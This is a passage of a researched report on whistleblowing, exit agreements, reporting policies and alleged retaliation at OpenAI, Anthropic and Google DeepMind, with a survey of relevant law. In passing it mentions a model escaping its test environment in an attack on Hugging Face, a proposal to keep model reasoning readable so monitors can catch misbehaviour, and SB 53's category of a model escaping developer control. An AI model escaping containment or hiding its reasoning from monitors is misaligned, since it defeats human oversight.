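AIWI, citing a later interview with Piper, reports that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her first article. OpenAI then told former staff in writing that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so. If that is accurate, Kokotajlo lost nothing. But when he refused to sign, he believed he was giving up most of what his family owned, which is strong evidence that he was sincere.

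### What Altman knew

On 18 May 2024 Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

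The leaked documents make these apologies harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a letter that set out the 60-day rule in plain language. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents of the holding company for OpenAI's equity. These contained the same rule, let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, and gave it full discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Vox asked OpenAI whether this contradicted Altman's statement and got no answer.

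AIWI concludes that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, were aware of the provisions. The documents don't establish this for Altman, because his signature shows that he had the chance to read the clauses but not that he did. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, so his denial may be true. Kwon has less of an excuse, because his letter was short and the rule was its main point. OpenAI's staff also routinely pressed the demand on departing employees, and one wrote that they were "just doing things by the book", so somebody with authority had evidently approved the procedure.

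Altman's claim that OpenAI has never taken back equity is also narrower than it sounds, because it would still be true if OpenAI had barred a critic from every tender offer.

### The release of former staff

OpenAI announced broader changes on 22 and 23 May. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees in a memo that it would not enforce existing clauses. CNBC, which saw the memo, reports that OpenAI also gave up non-solicitation clauses, which typically stop former staff from recruiting their old colleagues. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the people released as "a majority" of past employees.

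The release did not affect confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI made no firm promise about tender offers. Piper had asked for a commitment never to exclude anyone from them for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". This offers some reassurance but is not the commitment Piper requested.

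### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, though with much less money at stake. In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he knew from private information that the company had asked at least some employees to sign them. In July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed part of this on the forum. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had started removing them on 1 June because they conflicted with its mission.

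McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity. Someone who refused the terms would lose severance, the extra pay that companies usually offer to people they dismiss or lay off, but keep the shares they had earned. A start-up founder who joined the discussion said that templates he had received from an investor and a law firm contained both a ban on criticism and a secrecy clause. It is therefore plausible that Anthropic had copied common wording without much thought.

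Anthropic handled the secrecy clause less well. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A researcher who had left in mid-2022 replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden any mention of its existence. Anthropic then said it was not claiming that it had never offered confidential agreements, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. It had begun changing its contracts two weeks after Piper's first article, but had not told the public that they contained such terms. Habryka's post seems to have forced the disclosure.

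Anthropic's release was narrower than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic promised not to enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, whereas OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism of any kind for most former staff. A former Anthropic employee who wanted to complain about how managers treated people, for example, had less assurance. The researcher who left in 2022 reported that Anthropic had since released them completely, but the company's position on others remained uncertain.

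### Google DeepMind

The public knows much less about Google DeepMind's exit terms. The AI Safety Index, a set of company ratings by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, scores whether a company has made clear that its agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety concerns. According to AIWI, Google and OpenAI each received 7 out of 10 in the January 2026 edition, and Anthropic received the only 10, for stating this explicitly. These scores reflect published assurances more than the terms people actually sign.

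In April 2025, former employees told reporters that some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain could not work for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, often while still being paid. Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-compete clauses selectively. These clauses do not forbid criticism, but someone who still depends on the company for pay has a reason to delay it. Staff in California are less affected because the state does not enforce most non-compete clauses.

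Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori publicly criticised Google's military work as they left or soon afterwards, so any agreements they had signed did not stop them from doing so.

### The Right to Warn letter

The *Right to Warn* letter appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's release. Its thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

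1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by touching vested pay.
2. Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. Support open criticism, so that staff can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

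Seven people signed the letter by name. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee to give his name. Six others signed anonymously, four of whom were working at OpenAI at the time. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

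The fourth principle is the contentious one because it could give staff too much freedom. The employee alone would decide whether information concerned a risk and whether other routes had failed. Someone who judged wrongly could reveal valuable methods to a competitor or show an attacker how to bypass a model's safeguards, and the company could do nothing about it. Companies might respond by telling fewer employees about dangerous results, leaving fewer people able to object.

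The signatories had anticipated some of this. They agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. These conditions limit the risk but don't settle who decides that the process has failed. An independent body with the expertise to judge technical claims would decide this better than either the employee or the company.

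In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton warned that readers looking for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. The only specific allegation he found in the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter was Kokotajlo's claim that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin. That is a fair explanation for the missing technical detail, but a weaker one for the lack of even a general account of a decision that went wrong.

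OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff, and Google did not comment. By then OpenAI had already done most of what the first principle required, and Anthropic disclosed changes a month later. The companies have been slower to act on the other three principles.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. Besides the ban on criticism, they objected to terms that they said required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. Such terms could keep officials, as well as the public, from learning about a safety problem.

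AIWI found no disclosed action by the SEC. The SEC often closes inquiries without announcing them, so outsiders can infer little about the merits from its silence. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, and in August Senator Chuck Grassley asked him how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns states that staff may report to agencies such as the SEC.

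### What criticism would cost: an example

Suppose an OpenAI researcher receives $6 million in equity that vests evenly over four years, and the share price does not change. That is $1.5 million a year, the average stock pay per employee in 2025 according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*. After two years, the researcher has $3 million vested and $3 million unvested, and wants to leave and criticise the company.

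| Choice | Before May 2024 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Leave and stay silent | Sign; keep $3 million, lose $3 million | Keep $3 million, lose $3 million |
| Leave and criticise | Lose $3 million, risk the other $3 million | Keep $3 million, lose $3 million |

A researcher who leaves loses the unvested $3 million whether or not they speak. Criticism could have cost them up to another $3 million under the old terms, but it carries no further financial penalty under the current written terms.

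OpenAI's threat could work even if the company never carried it out. A researcher who saw a 30 per cent chance of losing $3 million in vested units faced an expected loss of $900,000. OpenAI now says it never cancelled any units, but the researcher could not have known this, and the secrecy clause kept former staff from telling each other whether they had lost theirs.

Criticising OpenAI today may still cost the researcher something, because the company controls tender offers. Suppose the researcher sees a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI will exclude a critic from them, and thinks that being unable to sell would cost half the value of the shares. The expected loss is then $150,000, which is a sixth of the earlier figure but could still make someone hesitate.

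### Coxon's forfeited shares

Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity under ordinary vesting rules. He told Axios that no shares vest until an employee has stayed for six months, and he left after four. He has not said how many shares he forfeited. If the grant vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have secured an eighth of it.

Anthropic did not punish him for speaking, since he would have lost the same shares if he had left silently for a different job. But the loss meant, as he put it, that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, which he also called irresponsible, so part of his criticism went against his own financial interest.

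*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its vesting threshold from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. The change was meant to attract staff, but it also means that a new recruit who becomes alarmed in the first few months can now leave with some vested equity.

### Shares that nobody can sell yet

Earlier vesting also leaves more former staff with shares they cannot freely sell. OpenAI has moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Former employees depend on OpenAI's goodwill to sell before the end of the lock-up, a period after the listing in which insiders may not sell. They also gain from a high valuation, which a damaging disclosure might reduce.

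People in this position sometimes speak anyway, as Andrew Ho did. He left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he cannot sell until the lock-up ends. The next morning he advised his former colleagues to sell whenever they could, saying that the leading labs were overvalued and could plausibly lose half their value after listing. A fall of that size would cost him about $350,000. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg 2026) reports that the shares are a huge part of his wealth and that he worries about them. However, he criticised OpenAI's valuation, not its safety, and news reports would not include shareholders who stayed silent because of the same worry.

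Anthropic's listing in November 2026 has weakened this hold. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. Someone with $3 million in shares could therefore have sold $300,000 that day and could sell about $1 million more within months. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the lock-up also covers former employees, but its stages depend on dates and financial results, not on what a shareholder has said about the company.

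Holders still benefit from a higher share price, but ordinary trading can easily change the value of their stake more than any criticism they might make. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.30. A stake worth $3 million at the opening lost more than $600,000 in two days. If a critical essay lowered the price by 1 per cent, the same stake would lose $30,000.

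## Reporting concerns inside the company, and retaliation

An employee who takes a concern to a manager instead of the public doesn't hurt the share price, but the company then knows who is worried and controls that person's job. Even so, three-quarters of the whistleblowers the SEC had rewarded by 2021 had first reported internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, which rates AI developers on how open they are about their reporting systems.

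### How a report travels at OpenAI

In October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, becoming the first frontier lab to make such rules public. OpenAI (2026) replaced it in January 2026 with a thirteen-page version. The new policy covers everyone working for the company, including interns and contractors, and it covers former employees only where European Union law requires it.

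OpenAI treats deliberately skipping a test that its Preparedness Framework requires as misconduct, a category that also covers fraud, harassment and leaks. When a researcher reports a skipped test, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator to collect documents and interview people, and normally updates the researcher within 30 days.

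If the colleagues overlooked the test, the report becomes an "AI safety concern". The Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The softer process is sensible because people would discuss risks less freely if every disagreement became an accusation. But the researcher will rarely know whether the omission was deliberate, so a serious breach could end up in the slower process.

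The 2024 policy set no deadlines and left feedback to the company's discretion. Someone worried about a product launch could expect OpenAI to refer the concern to the team responsible for the launch.

OpenAI shares a reporter's name only with people who need it. Its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, opened in April 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement of the new policy. The hotline lets investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters. The older policy also forbade staff from trying to identify them, but the new one omits that ban. OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity without consent, unless the law requires it, only in the policy's appendix for the European Union.

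OpenAI's policy lets staff go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. It does not give them the same freedom to go to journalists or independent safety groups, except in the European Union, where the law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published a reporting policy around the end of 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI stresses that other, unpublished policies cover ordinary lawbreaking and misconduct. Reports under the published policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the scaling framework, and staff can file them anonymously through an outside service called NAVEX. The policy would clearly cover the missing test but not a danger that the framework does not mention, though Anthropic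 told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its internal rules cover such concerns too.

Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In an earlier survey by the Institute, Google said it had a public policy and pointed to its code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. The Institute did not accept the code as a whistleblowing policy. Much of the information below about Google therefore comes from its own survey answers, which outsiders cannot check against a document.

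| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | General policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Google's code of conduct only |
| Who may report | Staff, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | Staff and contractors; also former staff and suppliers, by its own account |
| What counts | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the framework | Breaches of the code; also AI safety concerns, by its own account |
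| Who oversees reports | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board committee, Compliance or Legal, and HR, by its own account |
| Anonymous route | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own account |
| Deadlines | For misconduct only | None that the Institute found | Seven and 90 days in its 2025 answer, but the Institute gave little credit for them in 2026 |

Google also answered that some of its agreements contain confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that limit public disclosure, but not reports made inside the company or to regulators. Anthropic answered that its agreements contain nothing that could deter disclosures about AI safety.

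### What the ratings measure

AIWI rates the openness of companies' whistleblowing policies, not their quality. A company reaches Level 1 when it publishes its full policy and Level 2 when it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has reached Level 1, and none has reached Level 2. Anthropic has published a policy, but AIWI's table still marks it as unpublished, either because the table is out of date or because the policy covers only part of the subject. By comparison, a 2024 study that AIWI cites found that 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics.

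Future of Life Institute staff also judged quality, scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria taken mainly from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. They gave 0 where they found no information.

| Quality of the whistleblowing policy, July 2026 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 |
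| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Monitoring of the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

These averages are too close to rank the companies. The Institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous reporting, although the January policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The items on which all three companies scored zero are more informative. None of them showed the Institute that it measures whether its system works, trains staff to use it or lets an outsider audit it.

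A panel of outside experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability. The grades reflect each company's legal structure and how it has treated staff who speak up, as well as its reporting policy.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company and finds that the revision at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before it received them. AIWI still found no way for a reporter to appeal the outcome and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The Institute gave OpenAI full marks on the second point, but the published text supports AIWI here, since OpenAI promises only that it "may" notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations.

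### Company lawyers and other conflicts of interest

Critics objected mainly that company lawyers ran OpenAI's original reporting channel. Transformer pointed out that the same team would have to defend OpenAI if a complaint turned into a dispute. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which warns that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

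OpenAI's revision partly addresses this by putting Compliance in charge of the hotline and of tracking every report. OpenAI had also told the Institute that its investigators could open cases about senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. However, lawyers are still on the investigation teams, and the policy does not specify whom Compliance reports to. Investigators also take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome. This is normal for workplace discipline, but it creates a conflict of interest if the report concerns a product that the manager wanted to launch.

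Anthropic has a different conflict of interest, because the officer who oversees its safety framework also receives reports of violations. Version 2.2 of the framework promised that reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. The Institute still gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel covering senior executives.

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, since most people report internally first and would make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal. In AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders, one respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like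 termination".

### What counts as retaliation

Retaliation is when an employer punishes an employee for raising a concern. OpenAI's definition includes quiet punishments, such as isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Alex Turner's proposal at Google DeepMind went unanswered, but this was not retaliation because nobody punished him for making it.

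Showing that a complaint caused a dismissal is usually the hardest part of establishing retaliation. A dismissal soon after a complaint is suggestive, but people who complain can also break rules, and an employer can use a genuine offence as a pretext for dismissing a critic. The most useful question is therefore whether the company would have dismissed the employee for the same conduct if they had not complained.

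### Leopold Aschenbrenner

After an internal investigation, OpenAI accused Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of leaking information and dismissed them in April 2024. Both had worked on the Superalignment team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against theft by foreign states, and had shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. A few weeks later, a security incident prompted him to share it with some directors. The personnel department gave him a warning. He said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI told him that it fired him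 for this, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, this was retaliation even if he broke a rule by sharing the document, because without the memo he would only have been warned. No published record confirms the conversation he describes. Izmailov's dismissal on the same charge slightly supports OpenAI's account, since he is not publicly known to have complained about security. Office politics might also explain Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he apparently did not sign the staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return. William Saunders later told the Senate about serious gaps in OpenAI's security, which makes the memo's warning more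 credible but does not show why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner.

### Ryan Beiermeister

In February 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed erotic conversations in ChatGPT. She had been accused of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

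Timing is still the only public evidence that she lost her job because of her objection. OpenAI also had a duty to the colleague, and could not properly ignore a discrimination complaint just because the person accused had criticized a product. It would help to know when the colleague complained and what OpenAI had done in similar cases, but neither side has published that.

### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

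In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. A week later the company dismissed them in simultaneous meetings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had raised concerns about safety. In August, Balesni and others proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot read, because that reasoning helps researchers catch misbehaviour. He discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI development and says she and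 her colleagues had pushed for more cooperation on safety.

OpenAI's investigation began after The Information reported on 1 September that the company's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. Investigators suspected that the leak came through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that was helping METR. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and the three fired employees deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with outside evaluators.

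Korbak and Balesni had permission to talk to the outside researchers. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job". But both men say OpenAI objected to their use of disappearing messages on Signal, an app it had not approved for these conversations. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But they also prevent an employer from checking what an employee shared, so OpenAI had some reason for concern even if the conversations were innocent.

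Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

The lack of written reasons and the confusion over Wang support the charge that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext. But OpenAI was investigating a real leak and questioned other employees too. It had also put up with open dissent from Korbak, who once posted that he was glad to be allowed to say he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". After their dismissal, the three sent recommendations to the company's board and safety committee. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations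 and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes Congressman Greg Casar in its title. Casar promised to demand answers from OpenAI, but the public evidence does not show that the company fired whistleblowers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion but accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to withhold details. The case for retaliation would be strong if colleagues who used Signal in the same way had kept their jobs.

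The dispute also shows a gap in OpenAI's policy. The policy protects reports to public authorities, but METR is a nonprofit, and the same document lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The places it recommends for reporting misconduct include the security investigations team that questioned the three. Anthropic set clearer rules in October, when it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, except on subjects such as the design of its models. The three had asked OpenAI for similar rules. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns.

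They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to shut METR out. Later that month, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Cases at other companies

At Google DeepMind, an AI engineer of Palestinian heritage has brought a claim in a British employment tribunal, alleging that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for his opinions, according to the Institute's index. In another British case, Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google, alleged that the company made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. Google said the redundancy was part of a normal restructuring, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims.

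The Institute listed no public allegation of retaliation at Anthropic. That is a better record than OpenAI's or Google's, but it is limited evidence, because employees a company has quietly sidelined may never say so in public.

Outside these three companies, Devin Kim sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The timing is more striking than in any of the OpenAI cases, but only his side is public so far. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which are often the best evidence of its motive.

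### Pressure on outside critics

A company can also respond to critics it has never employed in ways that take up their time and money. This is not retaliation in the sense used here, because the company cannot dismiss or demote them.

During Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to him at home. OpenAI sought his private messages about a California AI safety bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics.

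That was a fair question to ask a group that had joined the case on Musk's side, since Musk ran a competitor, but it is a much weaker justification for demanding messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that he might be risking his career. OpenAI made him chief futurist four months later. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the expert panel for the *AI Safety Index*. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether she helped grade OpenAI.

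AIWI faced similar pressure after it campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the campaign began. Koch said that AIWI was comfortable with its legal position but had lost valuable time. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so the letter cannot be attributed to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

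## What the law protects

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister within weeks of her objection to erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The company denies that the objection was the reason. Even if it was, she may have had no claim as a whistleblower, because the law protects only certain complaints, called protected disclosures, from punishment by an employer. Whether a complaint qualifies depends mainly on what it was about, who received it, who made it and whether that person had reasonable grounds for it.

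### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation. It works well for someone who discovers fraud but badly for an AI researcher, because a company can build a model that its own staff consider dangerous without breaking any law. Beiermeister could have relied on it only if she had reasonable cause to think the plan she opposed was illegal.

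Federal law leaves a similar gap because Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time and has not yet done so for AI. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives nuclear energy in 1978 as an early example of these industry protections. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when a federal employee reports it.

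Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had realised beforehand that the model could escape its test environment and had told a government body. Hacking a company is illegal, but running a test environment with a weak spot generally is not, so the employee would have been reporting a danger that was not yet a crime.

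### The rules in force

The table lists the rules that matter most to staff of the three companies in December 2026. Under all the employment laws in it, people who had reasonable grounds for a report keep their protection even if the report turns out to be wrong.

| Law | Who has protection | Former staff | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Unclear | Breaches of law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can correct the problem | Damages; fine of up to $10,000 |
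| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle serious risks | Unclear | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues who can correct the problem | Court orders and legal fees, besides other remedies |
| New York Labor Law | Employees and contractors | Yes | Breaches of law; dangers to the public | Public bodies and supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
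| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, volunteers and others | Yes | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer and authorities; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and many other workers | Yes | Breaches of law; dangers to anyone's health or safety | Employer and listed regulators; others in limited cases | Compensation without a fixed limit |
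| US securities rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Yes | Possible securities violations | SEC | Penalties against the company |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. Anthropic and Google have very probably passed it by now. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, already listed both among the companies covered by California and EU rules.

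SB 53 helps whistleblowers most by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each breach. Any employee in California can therefore rely on section 1102.5 when reporting, for example, that the company skipped a test its framework requires.

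A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons with the new version, so an employee who had reported the change to the state would probably have had no breach to point to.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the definition could be broad enough to include everyone who works on information security or so narrow that it includes only part of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, might not have qualified.

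The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of the ways the law lists, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Institute points out that the law doesn't cover a risk of 49 deaths, or a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model. New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

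The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so Google staff in California could not use this part of SB 53 to report dangers in the Pentagon's lawful use of Gemini. Most of the recent resignations at Google DeepMind concerned that use.

Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the reporter monthly and inform directors every quarter. Employees can use the channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest suspicion but no reasonable cause could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

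The $10,000 fine for retaliation is unlikely to deter a company with $500 million in revenue, since it is 0.002 per cent of that sum. A lawsuit is a bigger threat. SB 53 lets a court grant temporary relief while the case continues, and requires the court to consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's RAISE Act, its counterpart to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen report that it will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to publish more detailed frameworks than California requires. Each new duty adds a kind of breach that whistleblowers can report. New York's existing labour law already protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger to the public, although people must normally try to notify their employer before going to a public body.

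Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignores a danger is therefore much more likely to be breaking the law in the EU than in the United States. The directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law, so it could help staff in Dublin or Paris but not usually those in San Francisco or London. People it covers can report to their employer, a national authority or the European AI Office, which has an online tool for whistleblowers.

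OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns about systemic risks through work for the company and tells the authorities. The wording is broad enough to include outside evaluators. But the code is a commitment to a regulator, so an evaluator may not be able to sue a company for breaking it.

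Google DeepMind's London staff depend on British law, mainly the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a breach of law or a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the breach or danger is outside Britain. It also cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Its threshold for danger is much lower than California's, but a worker who goes to a regulator must choose one from an official list, and the problem must fall within that regulator's responsibilities. The Act also excludes disclosures that are crimes, such as leaking official secrets, which limits what staff could reveal about classified military contracts.

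### Securities rules against silence agreements

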